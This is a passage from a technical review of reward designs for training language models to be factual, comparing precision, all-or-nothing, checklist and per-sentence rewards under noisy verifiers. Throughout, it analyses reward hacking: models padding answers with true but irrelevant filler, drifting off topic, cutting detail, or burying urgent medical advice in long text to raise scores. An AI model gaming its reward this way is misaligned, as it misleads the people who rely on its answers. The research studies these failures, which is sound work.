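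### What each term changed

The ablation varies the two weights. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and every reinforcement learning run starts from the supervised model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supervised model | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
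| Precision, count | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, both factuality measures improved, but the answers did worse in the judge's comparisons. The second run had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that general, correct statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both factuality scores in that run. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) saw a similar drop in answer quality when they trained a Qwen model on a VeriScore reward.

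The reward for the *number* of claims also raised precision, and filler explains how both can rise together. When a general statement is almost certainly true, its probability of being supported is above any break-even probability. If answer B, with 12 supported claims out of 20, adds 20 true but irrelevant ones, its precision rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and its S/(T+1) from 0.57 to 0.78, well ahead of A. *Core* (2024) found the same weakness in factual-precision metrics, which often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. A precision reward can therefore encourage padding as well as truncation. Which one a model learns depends on whether it is easier to leave out doubtful claims or to surround them with safe ones.

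The log count is probably too weak at λ = 0.01 to explain the difference between the first two runs. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying 4.8-point gain in precision adds nearly 0.05. The model trained without the count would also have earned a higher reward by writing this way, but it apparently didn't learn to in one pass through the prompts. Some of the difference may be chance, since there is only one result per setting and no error bars.

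Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. However, μ = 0.1 may be too small to discourage padding. Compared with the main model, the second run's precision is 6.4 points higher, which adds about 0.06 to the reward, and its win rate is 17.5 points lower, which subtracts about 0.02. By this estimate, the padded model would score higher than the main model on the main model's reward. The estimate uses benchmark results and GPT-4o's preferences, so scores on the training prompts, with the base model as judge, could differ. Still, the main model may have stayed relevant partly because training ended before it learned the higher-scoring style.

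The last row of the table shows a similar trade-off. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 added 11.4 supported claims and 4.2 unsupported ones, which left precision unchanged, but the win rate fell by 6.1 points. At λ = 0.1, the extra supported claims add about 0.03 to the reward, while the lost preferences reduce it by less than 0.01. Chen and colleagues consider both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 reasonable with the relevance term, depending on how much related information a developer wants in the answers.

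### Did rewarding precision shorten the answers?

Chen and colleagues' ablation does not show the effect they use to motivate their reward, that a model optimized only for factuality learns to write "much shorter and less detailed responses" because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. With the first term as the only reward, supported claims rose to 30.0 per answer, compared with 23.5 for the base model and 17.5 for the supervised model. Total claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1 per answer, but only because unsupported claims fell by more than half.

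Only the supervised stage, which selected the most precise answers offline, reduced detail. The introduction may also describe early experiments that the tables leave out. Later work, such as *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), cites Chen and colleagues for the general claim that rewards based only on precision favor short answers.

The smoothed ratio, S/(T+1), may be one reason online training did not have this effect. It halves the score of a perfect one-claim answer, so reducing a response to a single fact is no longer a good way to get a high reward. But it can't explain much of the added detail, because at 70% precision, going from 17.5 to 30 supported claims raises the ratio by only about 0.01.

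The supervised starting point more plausibly explains part of it. Supervised training had made the model's answers shorter than the base model's, so the model could probably still state many facts that it now left out, and including them would raise the reward whenever they were reliable enough. The model also wrote answers of several paragraphs from the start, so one-line answers were probably rare among the four rollouts, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples.

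The third possible explanation is filler, as the low win rate of 43.5% suggests. All three explanations could be true, and the ablation can't separate them. Doing so would require a run with plain S/T as the reward, another run that skips the supervised stage, and a count of how many of the new supported claims are relevant.

### True facts about the wrong subject

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then offered to say more about immigration law and gave a long series of correct facts about it. The answer was detailed and precise, but it told the reader almost nothing about Wildes. They note that, in the extreme case, a model would recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

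Suppose the reply contained two claims about Wildes and thirty about immigration law, and the verifier marked them all as supported. At λ = 0 it would score 32/33, or 0.97. An on-topic biography with 12 supported claims out of 20 would score 0.57, or 0.67 if the judge preferred it to the base model's answer. The off-topic reply would therefore score higher even if the judge rejected it. Amatya and colleagues later found such filler claims in the answers of the model they retrained with this reward.

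Verifier errors may widen the gap. Search results probably confirm general facts about immigration law more easily than details of one lawyer's career, so filler would have the same advantage that well-documented facts had in the earlier example.

A larger μ would penalize drifting off topic more heavily. Padding B with 20 filler claims gains 0.21, so even if the padding turned a certain win into a certain loss, μ would have to exceed 0.21 to outweigh the gain. But a larger μ also gives more influence to a judge that does not check facts. In Chen and colleagues' tests of existing models, GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model QwQ 32B to its non-reasoning counterpart 68% of the time, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. A strong relevance term could therefore reward detailed answers that merely sound right.

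The judge also compares each answer with the base model's answer, not with the other rollouts. If all four answers to a prompt lose, they all get W = 0, and the term cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. The term then doesn't distinguish an answer that drifts slightly from one that is entirely off topic.

### How far the factuality gain can be trusted

The evaluation used the original VeriScore, and training used a faster version with the same method and the same reliance on Google search results. A model that learned to make claims that search results easily confirm would therefore score higher on both. Chen and colleagues report no human check of the verdicts. Uniform verifier errors can't explain a gain of 23 points, but a shift towards easily confirmed claims could explain some of it, and the table doesn't show how much.

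A later comparison on other models found smaller and less consistent gains. *Only Say What You Know* included a baseline, based on Chen and colleagues' work, that used reinforcement learning with a continuous VeriScore reward. It measured VeriScore's F1 on five of the same six benchmarks, all but LongFact. The average rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell from 65.6 to 65.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 60.6 to 59.9 for Qwen3-4B. On Factory, where Chen and colleagues' Llama model had improved most, all three Qwen models got worse, by 1.8 to 2.8 points. The training prompts also differed, so the results don't show whether the choice of model explains the weaker gains.

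## Rewarding only responses with no detected error

Adding true filler to an answer with errors raises its precision reward because the errors become a smaller share of its claims. Rewarding only error-free answers removes this incentive, since true statements cannot offset a false one. Of the four example answers, only D would earn the reward. With a perfect verifier, standard GRPO would give D an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. A, with one error in 5 claims, would therefore get the same advantage as C, with 26 errors in 50.

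Chen, Asai and colleagues developed a reward of this kind called Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). It is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

### One verdict on the whole answer

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 selected the prompts whose replies contained checkable facts. Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google with the reference reply to each prompt, stored up to ten web pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search selects the eight passages from these pages that best match each new answer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then reads the prompt, the answer and the passages, and gives a single verdict.

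Under its instructions, an answer still scores 1 if it leaves things out or adds facts that the passages don't mention. Only a clear contradiction, such as a wrong date or name, lowers the score to 0. The system skips claim extraction, which makes it two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt. Their objective includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength.

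### If every claim had to pass separately

Suppose instead that a verifier judges T claims one by one, and the answer earns 1 only if all of them pass. With independent errors, a fully true answer passes with probability (1 − b)^T. If one claim is false, the verifier must wrongly accept it and also accept the T − 1 true ones. The difference between the two probabilities is

$$(1-b)^T - a(1-b)^{T-1} = J(1-b)^{T-1}$$

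For a = b = 0.05, this gives:

| Claims (T) | Fully true answer passes | Answer with one false claim passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.07 |

False rejections weaken this reward the most, because a single one fails the whole answer and a longer answer is more likely to get one. With b = 0.2 instead of 0.05, the difference is 0.10 at 10 claims and 0.001 at 30. False support matters less, since an answer with several false claims passes only if the verifier misses all of them.

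A precision reward makes better use of the same verdicts in long answers. With 30 claims and a = b = 0.05, one false claim lowers expected precision by 0.03, or 0.75 standard deviations of the noise that verifier errors add to it. The same claim lowers the expected all-or-nothing reward by 0.20, but this is only 0.50 standard deviations of that reward's noise. With 10 claims, the drops are closer, at 1.31 standard deviations for precision and 1.16 for all-or-nothing.

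The all-or-nothing rule also favors short answers. A fully true answer passes 60% of the time if it has 10 claims, but only 21% of the time if it has 30. Adding a claim that is true with probability q multiplies the expected reward by a + Jq, which is at most 1 − b, so even a claim that is certain to be true lowers the expected reward. This bias can rank bad answers above good ones. With the rates estimated earlier for VeriScore (a ≈ 0.40, b ≈ 0.04), an answer with 23 true claims gets a lower average reward than an answer with a single false claim.

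Errors compound less when they are correlated. Suppose b is zero for half of all answers and 0.1 for the other half, which keeps the average at 0.05. Fully true answers with 30 claims then pass 52% of the time instead of 21%. But those with b = 0.1 pass only 4% of the time, so the reward again favors facts that are easy to look up.

Long answers may also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If each answer has 30 claims and each claim is 90% likely to be true, 71% of groups of eight answers contain no fully true answer. With a = b = 0.05, no answer passes in 92% of groups. All eight rewards are then zero, and GRPO makes no update. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, describes the same failure for any task where an output needs several correct parts and the model rarely gets them all right.

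*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies an all-or-nothing rule to separate claim verdicts, for answers based on supplied documents. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes an answer, turns the answer's claims into questions, and answers those questions from the documents without seeing the original answer. The reward is 0 if every claim matches the new answers and −1 if any differs. To reduce random errors, the model answers each question several times and the majority decides. If errors were independent, a vote of three would cut b from 0.05 to 0.007, and a fully true answer with 30 claims would pass 80% of the time. But the vote cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time, as with repeated runs of Yazdani and colleagues' judge.

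### Why looking for contradictions helps

A verifier that looks only for contradictions has a much lower b, because a true claim passes even if the evidence doesn't mention it. In Song and colleagues' test, search results were far more often inconclusive than contradictory. But a is higher, because a false claim also passes when no retrieved page addresses it.

Accepting more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms suits long answers. A strict verifier with a = b = 0.05 has a J of 0.90. A lenient one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.005 misses half of all false claims and has a J of 0.50. But if every claim must pass, the difference in pass probability between a fully true 30-claim answer and one with a single error is 0.43 for the lenient verifier and 0.20 for the strict one. The lenient verifier separates the two answers better from 14 claims upwards.

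A high a also gives a weak model something to learn from. With the lenient verifier, a 30-claim answer passes 43% of the time if it has one false claim, 22% if it has two and 11% if it has three, so answers with fewer errors still earn a higher reward on average. This matters because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's biographies averaged 30 claims, about 21 of them incorrect, and a strict verifier would give nearly all of these biographies a reward of zero.

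Checking the whole answer in one pass also avoids multiplying T separate probabilities, but the error rates of that single verdict may still depend on length. The verifier receives eight passages whether an answer has five claims or fifty, so the passages probably cover a smaller share of a long answer and the verifier misses more of its errors. A long answer also contains more text that the verifier could wrongly flag as a contradiction. The first effect favors long answers and the second favors short ones, and only measuring the error rates at different lengths would show which is larger.

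The stored pages also came from a search based on a reference reply, so they may contain little evidence against an answer whose content differs from that reply's.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

For a yes-or-no reward, a and b can also describe errors on whole answers. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that under Dr. GRPO, such errors multiply the expected update by J. Under standard GRPO, the factor is

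$$J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and σ̃ that of the observed one. J cancelled for precision rewards when the chance errors were small, but a wrong yes-or-no verdict changes the reward from 0 to 1 or back, so it usually doesn't cancel here. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the factor is 0.70 if half the model's answers are right and 0.56 if only a tenth are.

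Their correction replaces each observed reward R with (R − a)/J, the same formula given earlier for precision. For Dr. GRPO, this restores the expected update. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction, so they also replace that divisor with an estimate of σ. To measure a and b, they set aside 20% of the training questions and ran the verifier on correct answers and deliberately corrupted ones.

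The correction helped in experiments with small models. On school mathematics, one reward model had a = 0.02 and b = 0.39. Correcting for these rates under Dr. GRPO raised a Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain with a real reward model. The largest gain on programming tasks was 1.5 points. Under standard GRPO, correcting the rewards without changing the divisor lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and raised it slightly with another. The full correction raised accuracy with both reward models.

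El Mansouri and colleagues use the same a and b for all prompts, so under Dr. GRPO their correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty, and it can't remove a bias towards short answers. Removing that bias would require separate rates for each length, and the corrected rewards would be very noisy. With separate verdicts and a = b = 0.05, a 30-claim answer would score about 4.9 if it passed and −0.06 if it failed. Fully true answers of that length would average 1, but nearly four in five would score below zero.

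Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noise only slows training or also changes its outcome. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt wrongly. In their simplest model of GRPO, p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the observed reward. If J is positive, errors become rarer. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, errors take over.

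They tested this by flipping the results of programming tests while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs per setting. Accuracy started at about 12.8%. After two passes through the data, it reached 20.8% with J = 1, 18.6% with J = 0.7 and 13.4% with J = 0. With J = −0.1, it fell to 0.2%. The theory also predicts that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, but the runs were too short to test this.

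The kind of error also mattered. With J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when all the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when they were all false acceptances. The formula suggests this is because learning starts more than twice as fast with false rejections, since σ(p) at the model's initial accuracy is 0.19 with false rejections and 0.44 with false acceptances. This result applies to errors on whole answers. False rejections of single claims can still do harm because they compound.

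The prediction that noise affects only speed assumes no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, training settles where the reward's pull balances the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. Binary RAR uses a KL penalty, so its verifier's errors could lower the final result too.

In the all-or-nothing rule with separate verdicts, J(1 − b)^(T−1) replaces J. This factor is positive whenever J is, so among answers of equal length, noise slows learning but does not reverse it. Between answers of different lengths, the reward can favor the worse answer, as in the example with 23 true claims.

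### Results against a continuous reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a continuous VeriScore reward on two sets of long answers: biographies and WildHallucinations, which covers people, places and other subjects from real conversations. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect claims. AlpacaEval gives a model general instructions and measures how often a judge prefers its answers, after adjusting for length.

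| Model and training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 81.9% | 50.5% | 66.2% | 41.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 61.1% | 32.6% | 46.9% | 38.4 |
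| Binary RAR | 46.5% | 28.9% | 37.7% | 43.0 |

For the larger model, the two rewards did almost equally well on WildHallucinations, and Binary RAR's lead came from biographies. They differed most on AlpacaEval, where scores fell 0.8 points (1.4%) with Binary RAR and 12.5 points (22.8%) with the VeriScore reward. The evaluation checked whether evidence supported each claim, which is closer to what the VeriScore reward measures, so Binary RAR's lower hallucination rate is unlikely to be due to the evaluation resembling its own reward.

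The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the yes-or-no rule, because Binary RAR also checks for contradictions instead of support and judges the whole answer at once. A clean test would need the same verifier for both rewards. The VeriScore baseline, as described, also lacks the relevance term used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

When training stops also matters. The stated rule was to stop if any general benchmark score fell by more than 10%, which helps preserve those scores. However, the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score in the table fell by more than that.

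### Fewer claims, but as many correct ones

Training with Binary RAR cut the larger model's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. The reward alone would allow a much shorter answer, so something else must have preserved the correct claims.

The KL penalty is the likely reason. For the objective that Chen, Asai and colleagues state, the best possible model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

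$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model. Every answer with R = 1 gains by the same factor, so long and short answers that pass keep their relative frequencies. A continuous reward instead increases the highest-scoring answers most, including those that score well because of filler.

This protection is fragile if long answers pass less often. With β = 0.001, a difference of one percentage point in the chance of passing would, at the optimum, favor the short answer by a factor of about 22,000. Training stops long before that point, but it still pushes the model toward short answers. In an ablation, β = 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval score, while β = 0.003 prevented this. The ablation probably used the smaller model, since the larger model's main run used 0.001 without this problem.

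The VeriScore-trained model raised its score with the same kind of filler that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had seen, and it also replaced details with trivially true generalities. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three variants to find out which features of Binary RAR prevent this:

- A yes-or-no reward for a VeriScore above 0.5 still made answers less useful. Filler can lift an answer over such a threshold.
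- The share of claims *not contradicted* again led the model to write correct but less relevant statements.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same whole-answer verifier taught the model to write in styles that the verifier preferred.

Binary RAR combines a yes-or-no reward, a search for contradictions, and a whole-answer verdict, none of which was enough alone. Adding filler can't raise a response's reward from 0 to 1 unless the filler takes the place of the error or keeps the verifier from detecting it.

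A different weakness of the yes-or-no reward is that it penalizes the true claims in a failing answer along with the false ones. *BALTO* (2026) addresses this by giving tokens separate signals.

### Saying "I don't know"

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer. With a perfect verifier, a guess with probability q of being right has an expected reward of q, so declining scores higher unless the model is certain. A precision reward that scores empty answers as zero has the opposite effect, because any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than declining.

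The 8-billion-parameter model learned to decline questions selectively. When instructed to admit uncertainty, it declined 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The share of all questions it answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. The abstract reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

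Based on the published accuracies, correct answers fell only slightly, from about 20% to 18% of all PopQA questions and from about 49% to 44% of all GPQA questions. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the model to answer every question, its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

### A comparison with nearly equal results

*Only Say What You Know* trained five models with each of the two rewards and got almost the same results with both. The table gives average F1 and precision over five benchmarks of long answers.

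| Model | F1: untrained | F1: VeriScore reward | F1: Binary RAR | Precision: untrained | Precision: VeriScore reward | Precision: Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

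The F1 scores under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. Binary RAR raised precision by at most 2.4 points and lowered it for three of the five models. The Llama models' gains in F1 came from recall, which rose from 67.7 to 81.0 for the larger one under Binary RAR, even though that reward gives no credit for detail. The Llama models were first taught to reason through supervised training, which may explain why their recall rose under both rewards.

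These results conflict with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues. In their experiments, Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%, but here it lowered precision from 30.7% to 29.6%. The training prompts and the evaluation verifier differed, but the evaluation alone seems unlikely to hide a gain of 30 points. *Only Say What You Know* uses both rewards as baselines, so it may have tuned them less carefully. The large gain evidently depends on more than the formula for the reward.

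### Requiring groups of criteria to hold together

An all-or-nothing rule can also apply to parts of an answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this with checklist rewards for medical questions. The usual reward adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, so an answer that lacks the most important advice can make up the lost points by meeting easy, less important criteria.

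Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on such a sum raised its score on detailed checklists from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model trained this way replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

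The same criteria were kept word for word but sorted into a few groups, each of which counted only if all its criteria held. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 34.9 and the checklist score to 33.8. Rewriting each group as one description, with a condition that voids it, gave 36.8 and 35.0. A version of the original training with answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, so length alone didn't explain the problem.

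When independent criteria are grouped, making one of them more likely to hold raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that all the others hold. In a group of five, that probability is 0.06 if each of the other four holds half the time and 0.66 if each holds 90% of the time. The same applies to claims under an all-or-nothing reward. Correcting A's only error earns the full reward, while correcting one of C's 26 errors earns almost nothing.

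The gain did not depend on requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group. Partial credit within each rewritten group gave a physicians' score of 36.3, and having the judge give a single overall score on the original checklist gave 36.7. Merging all criteria into one group gave 36.9, but the checklist score was lower, at 33.5, and in about two thirds of the rollout groups every rollout received the same reward. None of the successful versions rewarded each criterion separately.

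A checklist fixes what the answer must contain, so a response that leaves out required advice fails a criterion. With a list of extracted claims, leaving out a claim makes an all-or-nothing factuality reward easier to earn. Applying the all-or-nothing rule to groups of claims would not remove that incentive, but it would reduce the compounding of errors. With 30 claims in six groups of five and a = b = 0.05, one false claim lowers the expected share of passing groups by 0.12, or 0.72 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.75 for precision and well above the 0.50 for a single group of 30. Huang and Chen's sentence labels already apply an all-or-nothing rule to the claims in each sentence.

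## Adjusting the training signal sentence by sentence and claim by claim

The factuality rewards discussed so far, apart from Huang and Chen's sentence labels, give a whole answer one number, so the update pushes its true and false claims in the same direction. With a precision reward and a perfect verifier, the example answers D and A get positive advantages, and B and C get negative ones. The update reinforces A's false claim and discourages the 36 true claims in B and C, so it pushes 37 of the group's 76 claims the wrong way. With F1@20, which ranks the answers in the reverse order, the update pushes 39 the wrong way.

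Many of these wrong pushes cancel out over a long training run. An answer scores slightly higher when a given claim is true, so true claims get a better advantage on average. But this effect is small compared with that of the other claims. In an answer with 20 claims, each 60% likely to be true, the truth of one claim changes the supported count by 1, while chance variation in the other 19 has a standard deviation of about 2.1. With 50 claims, the standard deviation rises to about 3.4.

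Dense credit avoids much of this noise by giving the tokens of each sentence or claim their own signal, but a wrong verdict then affects those tokens at full strength.

### A fixed reward for each statement

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, placed rewards inside the answer instead of only at its end. They trained separate reward models for different kinds of error. Each model scores segments of the answer, and the score goes to the last token of the segment. The reward for token t is

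$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

where R_k(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives to segment j, T_j^k is the position of that segment's last token, and w_k is the model's weight. The final term is a KL penalty on the token a_t, given the text s_t before it. For question answering, one model scored the relevance of parts of sentences, another the factuality of whole sentences, and a third the completeness of the full answer. Human annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained a factual error. That is why the factuality model works on sentences.

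In a separate experiment on toxic language, scoring each sentence worked much better than giving the whole text a single score. GPT-2 started with a toxicity of 0.192, measured on the most toxic of four samples per prompt. Training with one score per text reduced this to 0.130, while scoring each sentence reduced it to 0.081 and produced more fluent text than the single score did.

The reward for a sentence in that experiment was the *change* in toxicity it caused. These changes add up to the difference between the toxicity at the start and at the end, so splitting the reward changed which sentences got credit but not the total. With a fixed reward for every factual sentence, the total can keep growing as factual sentences are added. In an illustration by Wu and colleagues, a sentence gets +0.3 for being relevant, and +0.5 if it is factual or −0.5 if it isn't. Each additional relevant and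 correct sentence would add 0.8, and a relevant sentence would raise the expected total if it were more than 20% likely to be correct. Their experiments left little room for padding, since the reference answers averaged about 65 words and the model worked from supplied passages.

More generally, suppose a supported claim earns c and an unsupported one costs d. Adding a claim that is true with probability q raises the expected total if

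$$q > \frac{1}{J}\left(\frac{d}{c+d} - a\right)$$

With c = d, the break-even probability is 0.50 for a perfect verifier and 0.18 for the lenient error rates estimated earlier for VeriScore (a ≈ 0.40, b ≈ 0.04). This threshold doesn't depend on how many claims the answer already has or how accurate they are, so a model can keep earning the bonus by adding safe filler. Wu and colleagues trained with PPO, which credits each token with its own reward and those that come later in the answer, so the decision to write another sentence gets credit for the bonus at the end of that sentence.

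*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to extracted claims in a method called RLFH. The model being trained also checks its own answer. It splits the answer into statements, compares each with retrieved documents, and gives it one of five labels, which range from "correct" to "wrong" and include "vague" for statements it can't settle. It also rates each statement's informativeness from 1 to 5. True statements earn a reward and false or unverifiable ones a penalty, scaled by informativeness. A text-matching algorithm finds each statement in the answer and puts the reward or penalty on the statement's last token.

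A second reward discourages short, empty answers. For each sentence it is

$$r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\!\left(\mu + \max\!\left(\epsilon, \sum_i g_i\right)\right)$$

where gᵢ is a number derived from the informativeness of statement i, and ε and μ set a minimum. The logarithm reduces the gain from packing more statements into one sentence, but it starts afresh with the next sentence. With μ = 1, a sentence with a total informativeness of 10 earns 2.40β, while two sentences with 5 each earn 3.58β. The formula therefore rewards spreading the same content over more sentences.

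The trained models did not pad, however. Wen and colleagues trained one Llama and one Qwen model and tested each on three tasks, and the number of claims fell in five of the six cases. On biographies, Llama's precision rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, while its correct claims barely changed (17.6 to 17.3). Qwen's precision rose from 46.7% to 52.3%, but its correct claims fell from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of requests it answered fell from 73% to 59%. The penalty for unverifiable statements may have outweighed the bonuses. Models might still pad under other weights, and the next section covers a direct test of fixed bonuses.

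### Flipping the sign of the advantage

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, keep GRPO's comparison between answers but use the verdict on each sentence to determine whether training makes that sentence more or less likely. Their method, FSPO (Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization), is for models that reason at length before answering. Training such models only on whether the final answer is correct can make them less truthful. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave truthful answers to 45.2% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 53.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart. When Li and Ng examined 200 questions that only the non-reasoning model got right, they traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning.

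FSPO checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. The verdict z is +1 if the passages support the sentence, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither. An answer's reward is 1 or 0 for the final result plus the average of its z values. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages A as usual, and FSPO then adjusts the advantage for the tokens of each sentence:

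$$\hat A = \begin{cases} z\,|A| & \text{if } z = \pm 1 \\ A & \text{if } z = 0 \end{cases}$$

The sign of a sentence's advantage therefore flips whenever it conflicts with the verdict. The update discourages a contradicted sentence even in the group's best answer and reinforces a supported sentence even in the worst. A sentence that the passages don't address keeps its answer's advantage and isn't automatically penalized.

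The table shows the results of training on 2,000 questions of this kind and about 8,500 mathematics problems. In HaluEval-QA, the model has to pick the correct answer from two options. HalluQA tests truthfulness in Chinese, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
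| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains come from the whole training run, not only from the flipped signs. On HaluEval-QA, all three models started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement there may come from learning to answer in the required form. In a more informative comparison, Li and Ng trained the Qwen base model with the final result as the only reward, with sentence scores added to the reward, and with both the sentence scores and the sign rule. The full method, FSPO, did best on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training. Its answers were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO and contained more supported sentences, so there was no sign of padding.

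The rule still gives the model an incentive to pad, because it reinforces true filler sentences in both good and bad answers. If each claim in the example is one sentence and all four final results are equally good, the average of z is 2P − 1, where P is precision, so the advantages are the same as for a precision reward. Ordinary GRPO then pushes all 20 claims in B down by 0.61, but FSPO pushes B's 12 true claims up by 0.61 and its 8 false ones down by 0.61, so on balance it reinforces a below-average answer. *BALTO*, the subject of the next section, balances the positive and negative signals within each response.

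A sentence is still a coarse unit, since many sentences mix true and false facts. If one wrong date makes the verifier mark a sentence as contradicted, FSPO penalises its true facts too.

### From a sentence to the words that state a fact

FARCA (Fact-Aligned Reliability-Aware Credit Assignment), a method from August 2026, assigns credit to individual facts and estimates how much to trust each verdict. GPT-4o splits every sentence of the model's reasoning into facts and, for each one, copies the shortest part of the sentence that states it. In "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer", it copies the words up to "chemist" for the first fact, only "physicist" for the second and only "writer" for the third. If the verifier rejects the third fact, the correction applies only to that word. The system matched about 98.3% of the extracted facts to their tokens.

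Such precise targeting may teach the model to swap one guess for another when it should have stopped after two professions. By the time the model reaches "writer", it has already written "and", which commits it to a third profession. Making "writer" less likely then mostly makes other professions more likely. A penalty on the whole sentence would at least discourage the "and" as well.

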